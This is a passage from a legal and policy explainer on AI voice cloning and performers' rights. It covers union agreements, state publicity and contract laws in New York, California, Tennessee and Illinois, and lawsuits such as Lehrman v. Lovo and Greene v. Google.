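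According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the agreement requires consent and payment for digital replicas but exempts "traditional AI" used for jobs such as character animation. It also exempts routine processing, including noise reduction, pitch adjustment and character rigging (building the digital skeleton that moves a character). An actor's pay can therefore depend heavily on how a change is classified. If a developer lowers an actor's pitch to turn a villager into a troll, the developer will want to call that processing, while the actor may feel that the troll is a second role.

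Formulas based on days are also hard to apply to games. A film has a fixed number of scenes, but a game character with a cloned voice could answer players for years with lines that software writes during play. Nobody could sensibly estimate how long an actor would have taken to record them all. The fee would have to depend on lines, players or time, and the game company would hold all those numbers.

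### Licences with voice-cloning companies

SAG-AFTRA has also made agreements with companies that sell voice clones directly. Cartoon Brew's *SAG-AFTRA And Replica Studios Ink Agreement On AI Voice Use* reported that in January 2024 the union announced one with Replica Studios, a Brisbane company, to license members' cloned voices for video games. The union presented it as new income for its members. MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* (2025) reported that the company would end its service on 30 June 2025 after struggling to raise money or make a profit, although independent game studios had adopted it. A licence with a company that has closed earns the actor nothing, though one failed start-up does not prove that consensual voice cloning cannot pay.

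The union's agreement with Narrativ, an online marketplace for audio advertisements, has the more detailed terms. SAG-AFTRA's *Deal Allows Members to Safely License Digital Voice Replicas for Audio Ads* explains that performers set their own price for each use, at or above the minimums in the union's Audio Commercials Contract. The brand sends an offer that names the product and includes a draft of the advertisement, and the performer accepts or declines. SAG-AFTRA adds that all the pay comes with health and retirement contributions, and that Narrativ must delete the clone and the recordings used to make it if the performer leaves. Erin Fritch, who co-chairs the union's commercials committee, said on SAG-AFTRA's podcast that performers would be "compensated in the same way as if they did the job in-person".

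SAG-AFTRA's *Narrativ FAQs* explains that the Narrativ deal is an addendum to the audio contract, so its minimum pay changes with that contract. According to SAG-AFTRA (2025), audio wages and use fees rise by 5%, 4% and 3% in April of 2025, 2026 and 2027, or about 12.5% in all. Bev Standing's recordings for the Chinese institute had no comparable terms. A Narrativ performer sees each script before the clone reads it and is paid for each reading.

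### Who counts the uses

All these formulas work only when the recipient is identified, the uses can be counted, and the payer keeps records. Film studios and advertisers can usually meet all three conditions because they already run payrolls and track residuals or use fees.

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character who resembles nobody in particular, so there is no performer to pay. For these characters, the 2023 agreement only gives the union notice and a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". Backstage quotes the actress Justine Bateman objecting that they pay no union dues and no pension or health contributions. The 2026 agreement also lets the union seek damages if a studio breaks the rules on synthetic performers, and these can exceed what a human would have earned for the part, according to the Association of Talent Agents.

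Counting uses is hard even when the person is known. The 2025 commercials deal includes an initiative to develop automated monitoring of where advertisements run, which suggests the union does not want to rely on advertisers' reports. Replicas make monitoring more urgent because software can produce many versions of one advertisement cheaply. A waiver for AI-personalised audio advertisements already covers spots whose wording changes with the listener's circumstances.

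SAG-AFTRA's published figures do not show how often replicas earn performers money. The union credits an earlier waiver for personalised audio advertisements with "hundreds of jobs" since 2019, but that waiver predates the AI version, so the number is not a count of replica jobs. Its $218.4 million valuation of the 2025 commercials deal covers all increases in pay and benefits over three years. The Joint Policy Committee's *Agreements and Waivers* page lists a standard Digital Replica Rider dated November 2025, which suggests that advertisers expect to need one regularly. The union may know more about the studios' use of replicas, because the 2023 agreement requires each studio to meet with it at least twice a year, on request, to discuss the studio's use of generative AI, but those meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements.

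## What do state laws add to the contracts?

State laws cover people the union's contracts cannot bind, such as a stranger with a voice cloner or a firm that hires non-union voice actors. Some forbid using a person's voice or likeness without permission, and others make certain contract clauses unenforceable. A few newer ones apply to companies that make cloning tools, or require labels on advertisements with computer-generated actors.

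Under state law, a court can also stop a use, which the film agreement's arbitrators cannot do. Section 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, *Action for injunction and for damages*, lets a person sue to "prevent and restrain" the use as well as for damages.

### Using someone without permission

For living people, New York still relies on its 1903 law. Section 50, in the New York State Senate's *Right of privacy*, now also lists "likeness" and "voice", but still applies only to advertising and trade. Section 51 adds exemplary damages, which punish the defendant, if the defendant acted knowingly. Neither section mentions digital replicas, so the courts have had to decide whether a clone counts as a person's "voice".

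Section 51 also has an exception that lets the copyright owner of a sound recording keep licensing or selling it if the voice actor's contract gave the owner that right. The exception covers the recording and does not mention a clone made from it, but a company with a broadly worded contract would probably cite it to defend a clone.

*N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F*, a separate law for the dead, protects people who lived in New York when they died, for 40 years after their death. It applies only to those who died on or after 29 May 2021, according to Ochoa's *New York's New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*. The law protects anyone whose identity had commercial value against use on products and in advertising. It also protects performers against digital replicas in films, recordings and live music. Heirs can recover the greater of their losses or $2,000, plus the user's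 profits, but only for uses after they register their claim with the state.

The replica rule was much weaker until December 2025. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025), prints the old words beside the new ones. The old rule applied only if the replica was likely to deceive the public into thinking the heirs had authorised it, and a producer could avoid it by putting a disclaimer in the credits. In scripted works, it covered only replicas that played fictional characters. It also excluded recordings of "other sounds" that merely imitate a voice, which would have given the maker of a cloned song an obvious defence. The legislature removed all these limits. Rothman's Roadmap notes that the old deception test gave creators more latitude and that estates now have more control.

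In *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*, Bigman reads the amended state law as no longer requiring commercial use for replicas. Another subdivision, however, still limits liability to use in products, goods or services, or in advertising and selling them. A film on sale is presumably a product, but a fan who posts a cloned song for free could argue that the law does not cover him.

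New York gives dead singers, but not living ones, an express right against replicas in films or on records. A living singer has to show that the replica was used for "advertising" or "trade", and according to Rothman's Roadmap, many New York courts have held that those words don't cover expressive works such as films.

California also has separate rules for the living and the dead. Section 3344 of its Civil Code lets living people sue over the knowing use of their voice or likeness on products or in advertising, with minimum damages of $750. Section 3344.1 extends protection for 70 years after death. A 2024 bill, AB 1836, added a rule against unauthorised replicas of dead people in films and recordings, with minimum damages of $10,000. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'* reported that the governor signed SB 683, on performers' likenesses, in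 October 2025. In 2026 he also signed SB 1111, which, according to Frankfurt Kurnit, expressly brings digital replicas into the state's publicity law and applies its false impersonation rules to some uses of them.

Tennessee went further with the ELVIS Act, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024). It defines a voice to include "a simulation of the voice of the individual", which covers clones. The use also no longer has to be in an advertisement. Anyone who publishes, performs or otherwise makes available a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise it, is liable. Wilson Sonsini's *The ELVIS Act* points out that a deepfake could therefore trigger liability even without a commercial use. According to Alston & Bird, a court can award money or an injunction, and a violation is also a misdemeanour punishable by up to eleven months and twenty-nine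 days in prison.

Tennessee's publicity right lasts ten years after death and then continues until two years pass without commercial use. Under the 2024 act, "use" includes the commercial availability of a recording or film in which the person is readily identifiable. If a dead singer's old album stays on a streaming service, the right may therefore last more or less forever without the heirs doing anything.

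Illinois amended its publicity act in the same year, effective January 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0836* prohibits anyone from knowingly distributing to the public a recording or film that they know contains an unauthorised replica, whether or not it advertises anything. Its definition of a replica is narrower than New York's because it covers only works in which the person "did not actually perform or appear". New York's and California's contract law also cover a real performance whose "fundamental character" someone has materially altered. If a studio altered an actress's delivery of a line from cold to tender, Illinois's replica rule would probably not help her.

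Tennessee and Illinois both sensibly let a record company with an exclusive contract sue over a clone of its artist, since the company loses sales too and can better afford a lawsuit. But Illinois defines an unauthorised replica as one made without the consent of "the appropriate person or persons" under its enforcement section, which now includes the record company, so a label could argue that its own consent is enough. The legislature can hardly have meant this, and a court would probably resist it, but the artist would have to win the argument. Tennessee's wording avoids the problem because liability there depends on whether the individual gave permission.

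### Testing a clause

The second group of laws applies to people who signed a contract. California's law came from a 2024 bill, AB 2602, and is now the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*. It makes a replica clause unenforceable if the clause meets all three of the section's conditions.

Suppose a voice actor in Los Angeles spends a day in 2026 recording an audio guide for a museum. Her contract provides that the company "may simulate Performer's voice, by any technology, for any project, in perpetuity". She has no lawyer, and no union contract covers the job. A year later the company clones her voice for guides to four other museums and for an insurance advertisement.

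1. **Does the clause allow a replica "in place of work the individual would otherwise have performed in person"?** Almost certainly. The company might reply that it would never have hired her for the other guides and would have used a stock synthetic voice. But the condition concerns what the clause allows, and this one allows the company to replace her on any project at all.
2. **Does it lack a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses"?** Yes, since "any project" describes nothing. There is an exception for uses consistent with the terms of the contract and with the "fundamental character" of the recording. That would let the company correct a painter's name she mispronounced. The company might say that everything is consistent with a contract that permits everything, but on that reading the exception would swallow the rule, and an insurance advertisement is in any case a different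 sort of recording from a museum guide. The four new guides are the hard case, because they sound just like the job she did.
3. **Was she without a qualifying lawyer or union?** Yes.

The company therefore cannot rely on the clause for the advertisement, and probably not for the new guides either.

The clause would stand, despite its vagueness, if a lawyer had negotiated the replica rights for the performer and she had signed or initialled clearly stated terms. An agent who is not a lawyer would not count as representation. The clause would also stand if a union represented her and its contract expressly addressed replicas, but her protection would then depend on what the union had won. The film agreement has its own rule on specific descriptions, in almost the same words as the state law.

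A clearer clause could be worse for her. If the contract let the company use a clone of her voice in its museum guides until 2036 without further payment, the description would be reasonably specific, and the clause would bind her even if she had no lawyer. Section 927 sets no fee or time limit, so it does much less to protect people from bad terms than from vague ones.

The section does not give her any money either. Once the clause is unenforceable, the company has no consent, but to recover money she has to sue under another law, such as Section 3344, which fits the insurance advertisement well. The rest of her contract survives, apparently including any promise not to license her voice to somebody else, because the first section does not affect exclusivity grants. She could then be left with a voice that neither the company nor its competitors may clone.

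California's rule applies to new performances that a company fixes on or after 1 January 2025, even if the person signed the contract earlier. A clause like the one Mike Cooper accepted in 2016 would be open to challenge if California law governed it.

New York and Illinois have close copies, and the differences matter:

- The New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* has muddled wording on representation. In California a lawyer and clear, signed terms are both necessary. New York's text describes someone who was not represented by a lawyer "and the licensing terms are not stated clearly and conspicuously". A company could read this to mean that bold type and separate initials save the clause even if the performer had no lawyer. New York probably meant to follow California, but its words don't quite do so.
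- The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0830* has no exception for uses consistent with the original job, which favours the performer. But it covers only agreements that people entered into after it took effect on 9 August 2024, so it does nothing about a clause from 2016.

California's bill was much broader when it was introduced in February 2024. The original text, the California Legislature's *Contracts against public policy* (2024), also covered clauses that let a company use a person's voice and likeness "to train a generative artificial intelligence system". Any such clause had to "clearly define and detail" all the proposed uses, a stricter test than the one that became law. The bill was also retroactive and would have required companies to tell people in writing that their old clauses were unenforceable. None of these provisions became law. The California Assembly Privacy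 and Consumer Protection Committee reported that the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, opposed the bill unless it was amended, and that the committee's amendments adopted many of the association's requests. This does not show who wanted the training language removed. The Illinois bill also lost a reference to AI systems before enactment, judging by the synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4762* (2024).

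### Toolmakers and labels

The ELVIS Act is unusual in also making some toolmakers liable. It covers anyone who makes available an algorithm, software or service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's" photograph, voice or likeness, if they know that individual did not authorise it. Someone who tunes a model on one singer's recordings and shares it online closely fits this description. The rule applies before anyone releases a song, which is useful because there may be thousands of songs by the time one is released.

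A general voice cloner's main function is to copy whichever voice a user uploads, not the voice of a particular individual. A plaintiff could argue that the rule still covers it because every clone is of a particular individual. That reading would make the word "particular" add very little, so a court would probably prefer the narrower one. The most widely used tools would then fall outside the rule, unless the company offers ready-made voices of real people. TikTok's first text-to-speech feature, which read everything in Bev Standing's voice, would have come closer to being covered, though TikTok would have been liable only from the time it knew she had not agreed.

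In Illinois, by contrast, anyone who "materially contributes to, induces, or otherwise facilitates" a violation may be liable, but only after gaining actual knowledge of it. Liability doesn't depend on the tool's main purpose, so the maker of a general-purpose cloning tool could be liable for a particular user's violation once it knows about it. Companies that only store or transmit material avoid liability if they remove it promptly after notice, as under the takedown system in federal copyright law. Internet and phone companies are liable only for replicas they create themselves.

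New York also regulates advertisements with synthetic performers, for whom nobody can give consent. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires whoever produces an advertisement to "conspicuously disclose" any synthetic performer they actually know it contains. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* that the law took effect on 9 June 2026. SAG-AFTRA was its biggest supporter, while the American Association of Advertising Agencies complained of "compliance uncertainty".

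The penalties under New York's disclosure law are small compared with the cost of a national campaign, and the law does not specify whether each airing is a new violation. It gives actors no express right to sue, according to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*, so enforcement probably rests with the attorney general. It also exempts audio advertisements, which hurts voice actors, whose work is among the easiest to replace.

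California's version, SB 1050, became law in September 2026. MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) describes it as covering AI-generated "figures or voices", which appears to close that gap. The advertisers said it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version gave "no human performer is depicted" as an example of an adequate label and treated violations as false advertising. Part of the background was Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" that, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, had signed with a talent agency and appeared in several advertisements.

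Labeling an ad as AI-generated informs the audience and may embarrass the advertiser into hiring a person, but it does not compensate the people whose faces and voices the generator was trained on.

| Law | Who it protects | Uses it covers | After death | Remedies | Training a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, sections 50 and 51 | Any living person | Advertising and trade | None | Injunction; damages, with exemplary damages for knowing use; misdemeanour | Not mentioned |
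| New York, section 50-f | People living in the state when they died, from 29 May 2021 | Products and advertising; for performers, also replicas in films, recordings and live music | 40 years | Losses or $2,000 if greater, plus profits; punitive damages | Not mentioned |
| California, Civil Code 3344 and 3344.1 | The living, and dead people whose identity had commercial value | Products and advertising; for the dead, also replicas in films and recordings | 70 years | Losses or $750 if greater; $10,000 minimum for a dead person's replica in a film or recording | Not mentioned |
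| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Everyone | Advertising and fundraising; any knowing unauthorised publication; tools for copying a particular person | 10 years, then until two years without use | Damages; injunction; misdemeanour | Not mentioned |
| Illinois publicity act | Everyone | Commercial use; knowing distribution of an unauthorised replica | 50 years for commercial uses | Losses and profits, or $1,000 if greater | Not mentioned |
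| Contract laws of California, New York and Illinois | People who sign service contracts without a qualifying lawyer or union | Vague clauses allowing a replica to replace their work | Not applicable | Clause unenforceable | Not mentioned, though California's first draft covered it |
| New York advertising law | Audiences, and actors indirectly | Visual advertisements with synthetic performers | Not applicable | Civil penalty of $1,000, then $5,000 | Not mentioned |

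### Uneven coverage

In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office described many existing state laws as "written too narrowly to cover all types of digital replica uses" (quoted in Hughes Hubbard & Reed's account of New York law). The usual problem was that the laws applied only to commercial uses, but a cloned voice in a hoax phone call or a free song online harms the speaker without selling anything.

Tennessee and Illinois dropped that requirement for replicas, and New York largely did so for dead performers. Other states have since passed their own laws. Montana's governor signed an act on property rights in name, voice and visual likeness in May 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. In March 2026 Washington amended its personality rights law to cover a "forged digital likeness", according to MLex's *Legislation protecting Washingtonians from AI deepfakes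 enacted by governor* (2026). Congress could override all of these state laws.

The commercial requirement kept publicity law from applying to most news, satire and drama. Laws that drop it have to rely on free-speech exceptions to protect those works. Tennessee's list of exceptions opens with the words "To the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", which tells a filmmaker little beyond the fact that the Constitution applies. Bigman thinks such exceptions are probably enough for the new laws to survive a general challenge, but that courts will have to decide case by case what they protect.

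State laws also differ in their exceptions. Suppose a documentary shows a realistic replica of a dead singer, as herself, giving an interview she never gave, without telling the audience that it is invented. The film actors' agreement leaves her family to rely on state law. New York exempts works that show a dead performer "as themself, including some degree of fictionalization", so the producer may not need permission. Before December 2025 the exemption applied "regardless of the degree of fictionalization", so a wholly invented interview is riskier now. Illinois's exemption does not apply if a reasonable viewer would think the recording authentic. Tennessee's does not apply if the film was meant to give that impression and does, and Bigman describes California's as having the same limit for documentaries. A caption reading "dramatisation" would probably keep the film within the exemption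 in those three states. It might make no difference in New York, where the legislature has just abolished the disclaimer defence.

A producer who releases a film nationally will presumably follow the strictest state's law, giving it some effect in every state. But families cannot count on that protection, because New York's right depends on where the performer lived at death, and a lawsuit is expensive relative to the guaranteed minimum of $2,000 in damages.

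Legislators were still adding to the variety of state laws in 2026. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026) describes bills that would require takedowns of unauthorised replicas or legal counsel for replica agreements. Several states were considering protection for up to 100 years after death. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2026), introduced in May, would extend that state's protection after death from 40 years to 70.

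## What have courts decided about cloned voices?

American courts dealt with imitated voices long before software could clone a voice. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a television commercial, but her agent declined. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been Midler's backing singer for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. People who knew Midler thought they were hearing her. The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial didn't use Midler's name, picture or recording.

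*Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), which the singer Bette Midler won on appeal, is still the starting point for voice cases. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that sellers commit a wrong under California common law if they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. California's publicity statute did not help Midler, because it covers the use of a person's own voice and the voice in the commercial belonged to Ula Hedwig, who was hired to imitate her. A jury later ordered the advertising agency to pay $400,000.

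Tom Waits, who refused on principle to do commercials, brought the next big case. Frito-Lay's agency based a radio jingle for Doritos on his song "Step Right Up", which makes fun of advertising, and hired a musician who had performed Waits's songs for years to sing it. The agency's lawyer had warned of a possible lawsuit before the commercial aired. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both sums in 1992. The largest part of the compensation, $200,000, was for the injury to his feelings, and $100,000 was for the market value of his services. A court that follows Waits can therefore award much more than a licence would have cost.

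The Midler rule easily covers a company that deliberately clones a star's voice for a commercial. It gives less protection to most working voice actors, because the public may have heard them hundreds of times without knowing who they are.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

The most detailed American ruling on AI voice clones concerns two actors of that kind. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Judge Paul Oetken (2025) ruled on a motion to dismiss, so he had to decide whether the actors' claims could succeed if everything they said was true. The facts below are therefore the actors' account, which no court has tested.

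In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, offered Linnea Sage $400 to record test scripts for radio advertisements. She asked what he would use them for. He answered that they would stay inside the company and so "will not require rights of any sort". She then asked specifically about broadcasting and got the same answer. The actors say "tomlsg" was Tom Lee, a co-founder of Lovo, which sells synthetic voice-overs by subscription.

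In May 2020 another anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Paul Lehrman for $1,200 to make recordings for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the client would use the scripts for nothing else, and asked whether anyone might rearrange the words. He delivered the recordings only after the client reassured him on both points.

In July 2023 Lehrman and Sage heard an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* narrated partly in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. Lovo was selling that voice as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's as "Sally Coleman". It had also played Sage's real recording next to her clone at a 2020 investor event. When the actors' lawyer complained, Lovo replied that its use of the voices was "fully permissioned", that they had sold very little and that it had withdrawn them. The actors say both voices stayed available.

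They sued in May 2024, and their amended complaint listed sixteen claims. Grouped by type, this is what happened to them in July 2025:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Goes ahead | The chat messages plausibly limited what Lovo could do |
| New York publicity law | Goes ahead | "Voice" in the statute covers a clone |
| New York consumer-protection law | Goes ahead | Lovo promised customers rights it plausibly did not have |
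| Copyright: playing Sage's recording to investors | Goes ahead | Lovo used the recording itself, for promotion |
| Copyright: training the software | Dismissed, with leave to amend | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright: the clones' speech, and customers' use of it | Dismissed | Imitating a voice does not copy a recording |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices were the product, not a sign of who made it |
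| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no recoverable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion, unfair competition | Dismissed | New York's publicity statute replaces such claims |

The fraud claims failed, which may seem harsh because most people would find the alleged deception the worst part of the story. New York limits fraud damages to money the victim actually lost, and Lovo had paid both actors the agreed price. Courts also normally treat a promise that the other side never meant to keep as a matter for contract law.

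### Why trademark law did not help

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets celebrities sue when an advertiser uses their image, or a lookalike, to suggest an endorsement. Oetken saw no reason to exclude voices from this protection, and he rejected Lovo's argument that only celebrities can claim it. The actors' trademark claim failed because a trademark tells buyers where a product comes from, and clients were buying the voices themselves. He compared the case with one in which Babe Ruth's daughters could not use trademark law to stop a publisher from printing photographs of him in a baseball calendar, because the photographs showed what was in the calendar and did not indicate who had made it.

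Oetken also worried about what would follow if the actors won on this point. Trademark law does not require intent to copy, so Sage could sue a newcomer to the business who naturally sounds like her. People can also sell trademark rights, and he mentioned a case in which the Cousteau Society, which held Jacques Cousteau's rights, stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business. A company that bought an actor's voice as a trademark might be able to do something similar.

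The actors' false-advertising claim failed too. Lovo had truthfully told its customers that the voices were clones. It had also promised them full commercial rights, but the federal statute covers false statements about a product's "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin", and Oetken held that licensing is none of those.

### Copyright and the imitation of a voice

Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, copyright in a sound recording does not stop anyone from making a new recording that imitates its sounds, however closely. Lovo's software, Genny, generated audio of sentences that Sage had never recorded, so its output was not a copy of anything she owned. Oetken did not decide the unusual case of a clone that reproduces an existing recording exactly.

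Sage could still sue over the investor presentation, in which Lovo had played part of her real recording. Fiverr's standard terms let a voice-over buyer use the work forever, but not in commercials. Buyers must pay for a higher tier to use it to promote a product, and Lovo conceded that it had not paid for one.

The training claim failed because the actors repeatedly said that Lovo had used their recordings to train Genny but never explained, even in general terms, what training is. Copyright consists of particular rights, such as the right to reproduce a recording or to distribute copies, and Oetken could not tell which of them Lovo was supposed to have infringed. He thought the gap might be "straightforward" to fill from public information about AI systems and allowed the actors to try. The ruling therefore does not mean that training on someone's voice is lawful. Lovo had also raised fair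 use, the defence that permits some copying without permission, in a single sentence, and Oetken refused to decide the question on that basis.

Oetken's reasoning about permission matters more for consent. Lovo argued that Fiverr's terms allowed it to train on the recordings because training is not a commercial. Oetken found that the chat messages had plausibly overridden those terms. The client had assured Lehrman that the recordings were for academic research and told Sage that she was reading test scripts. Neither description covers building a commercial product. On that reasoning, a performer who asks how the recordings will be used before delivering them can limit training without a lawyer or a formal contract.

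### The claims that survived

Lovo argued that New York's legislature must have meant to leave replicas of the living alone, because it had written a replica rule only for the dead. Oetken disagreed. New York's top court had already accepted in 2018, in the actress Lindsay Lohan's case over a video game, that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait" under the statute, so he reasoned that the legislature had no need to add the living. He considered "voice" to be, if anything, a broader word than "picture", because it does not refer to any particular medium.

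Giving the clones invented names did not protect Lovo either. The actors had sworn statements from colleagues who recognised the voices, and Lovo had advertised its clones as "practically indistinguishable" from real voices, a claim that makes it hard for a company to deny the resemblance in court.

Whether the actors had sued in time was a closer question. New York allows one year to sue from the date of first publication, whether or not the victim knew about it, and Lovo had been promoting the voices since 2020. But a new publication on a different occasion starts a new one-year period. Oetken reasoned that Genny kept producing new recordings in the actors' voices, unlike an old photograph that stays on a website, and he let the claims continue so that the actors could look for evidence. If other judges agree, a company that keeps selling a clone could still be sued years after the first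 clip appeared.

On the contract claims, Lovo argued that anonymous chat messages could not satisfy New York's rule that some agreements need a signed writing. Oetken held that a screen name can serve as a signature. He also found it odd for Lovo to dispute that Fiverr's terms were a binding agreement, since those terms were its only plausible basis for using the recordings.

The consumer-protection claim may worry the industry most. Lovo told its subscribers they were getting full commercial rights. If using the clones violated New York's publicity law, the subscribers could also be liable, so what they bought was worth less than Lovo promised. Oetken let the actors sue over this as competitors who had lost work to Lovo. The actors have not sued any subscribers, but the opinion gives advertising agencies a reason to ask their suppliers where a voice came from.

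### The case since July 2025

The actors rewrote the training claim in a second amended complaint. Lovo moved to dismiss it in September 2025 and argued in its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the new version was still "conclusory, speculative" and inconsistent with public information about the technology. Oetken set a hearing for 16 June 2026, but Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company closes and a trustee sells its assets to pay creditors. Oetken paused the case on 28 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026).

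When the case paused, Oetken had not decided the training claim or whether the actors could represent a class. The actors had proposed a class of everyone whose voice Lovo used without permission or proper pay, and Lovo had advertised that it built Genny from thousands of voices. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 in its bankruptcy petition. If a thousand people shared that sum, each would get less than $250 before legal costs.

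The trustee may also try to sell the software, and perhaps the voices with it. The 2026 film agreement protects performers in such a sale, but Lehrman and Sage lack that protection and have only a few chat messages with the company, which is closing.

### Other lawsuits

Two audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, sued the voice company ElevenLabs in a Delaware federal court in 2024, alleging that it had built two of its ready-made voices, "Bella" and "Adam", from their recordings. The parties settled, as Bev Standing and TikTok had done, so the court did not decide who was right.

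David Greene's lawsuit against Google is the most closely watched case still in progress. Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a news programme on the American public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. In September 2024 Google added a feature to its NotebookLM software that turns a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation between two AI hosts. Greene alleges in his complaint, Mao and Stein's *Greene v. Google* (2026), that the male host has his sound, cadence and mannerisms, and that users have made millions of podcasts with it. He has no direct evidence that Google used his recordings, but infers it from his fame, the resemblance, and how easily Google could have obtained his broadcasts.

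Google told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the allegations were "baseless" and that it had based the voice on a professional actor it hired and paid.

If that is true, Greene's case begins to resemble Midler's. The California statute, as the Ninth Circuit read it in 1988, would probably not help him, because the voice would belong to the actor. His common-law claim could still succeed if Google asked the actor to sound like him, but not if the actor naturally talks that way. Google's casting notes may therefore be the most important evidence. If Google instead cloned Greene's voice from his broadcasts, both claims become much stronger.

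Google has lost the early rulings in a former NPR host's lawsuit over an AI voice, but none of them settled whose voice it is. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October a California state judge rejected Google's argument that the complaint would fail even if everything in it were true.

Other plaintiffs object mainly to how companies built their systems. They include the book narrators suing Google and Meta, which moved in late July 2026 to have the cases dismissed. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and several other musicians have filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts against Suno, whose software generates songs. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes their complaint as being about extracting and exploiting musicians' "identifying attributes". These allegations may be harder to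 prove than Lehrman's, because a narrator whose voice was used to train a large model may be unable to identify any output that sounds like her.

### Does copyright law displace publicity claims?

Google's main legal argument against Greene was preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. The Copyright Act preempts a state claim if the claim concerns the kind of material that copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one of copyright's own, such as the right to make copies. The plaintiff can then sue only for copyright infringement, which performers who do not own their recordings cannot do.

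Google moved the case to federal court in March 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), Google argued that Greene's claims rest on the copying of his sound recordings. Greene's complaint gives this argument some support, since its first paragraph accuses Google of using "stolen copies" of his voice to train NotebookLM. Greene answered that copyright does not cover a voice, and that a publicity claim has an extra element that copyright lacks, the taking of a person's identity.

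Judge Charles Breyer agreed with Greene in July and sent the case back to the state court. *Google suffers another legal setback* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that he held the claims concerned the likeness of the voice NotebookLM produced, not the material used to train it. Oetken had reached the same result in the Lovo case, reasoning that New York's statute protects a person's identity. He did so only in a footnote because Lovo had raised preemption in passing.

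In the leading case on the other side, the rapper 50 Cent sued fellow rapper Rick Ross for violating his right of publicity by sampling "In Da Club" on a mixtape. 50 Cent did not own the copyright in the recording, and in 2020 the Second Circuit ruled against him in In re Jackson, named for his legal name, Curtis Jackson. The court treated his claim as an attempt to control the copyrighted recording. It distinguished the recognisable sound of his voice, which copyright does not cover, from the work that contains it, which copyright does cover. Oetken quoted this distinction when he dismissed the copyright claims over Genny's speech.

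The distinction worked well enough when people either sampled a record or hired an imitator. A company that clones a voice does a bit of both, first copying real recordings and then generating new speech that contains none of them. Breyer and Oetken concentrated on the second step, which is probably right when the complaint is that the public hears a particular person. A claim about the first step alone is more at risk of being displaced by copyright law. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, reports that a New York federal judge confirmed in December 2025 that copyright law displaces claims for unjust enrichment over the training of language models. That case was about a publisher's articles and involved no publicity claim, but the same reasoning could apply to a narrator who objects only to the copying of her audiobooks.

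Defendants can also argue that Congress chose to let people imitate recordings, and that a state law against cloned voices takes that freedom away. The footnote in the Lovo opinion doesn't address this argument. The better reading seems to be that section 114(b) limits what the owner of a recording can stop and doesn't decide whether an advertiser may use someone's identity, and Midler has stood since 1988. But this response concerns human imitators, and a state law that forbids a clone in a free song, with no advertisement involved, would be a harder case.

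### What a plaintiff has to prove

In New York, a living person must show that the defendant used her voice within the state, for advertising or trade, and without her written consent. She must sue within a year of the latest publication. She does not need to be famous, but someone must be able to recognise her. Lehrman and Sage relied on recognition by colleagues in the business, and Judge Oetken thought this was "easily" enough at that early stage.

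In California, the Midler rule protects only widely known voices. Other plaintiffs have to rely on the statute, which requires that the defendant knowingly used the plaintiff's own voice. Contract claims depend on what the parties wrote to each other, so a performer who has kept the messages is much better off than one who agreed to everything by phone.

Copying is harder to prove when the company denies using the plaintiff's voice. Lovo admitted that it made the two voices from the Fiverr recordings, so the actors mostly avoided this problem. Greene has no such admission, and only Google knows exactly what it recorded and trained on. He will have to get that information through pretrial discovery or persuade a jury by playing the two voices side by side.

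No American court appears to have held a company liable, after a trial, for an AI voice clone. American judges have so far decided which claims may proceed, and a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts. The Tokyo court that ruled for Kenjiro Tsuda in September 2026 went further than any American court has.

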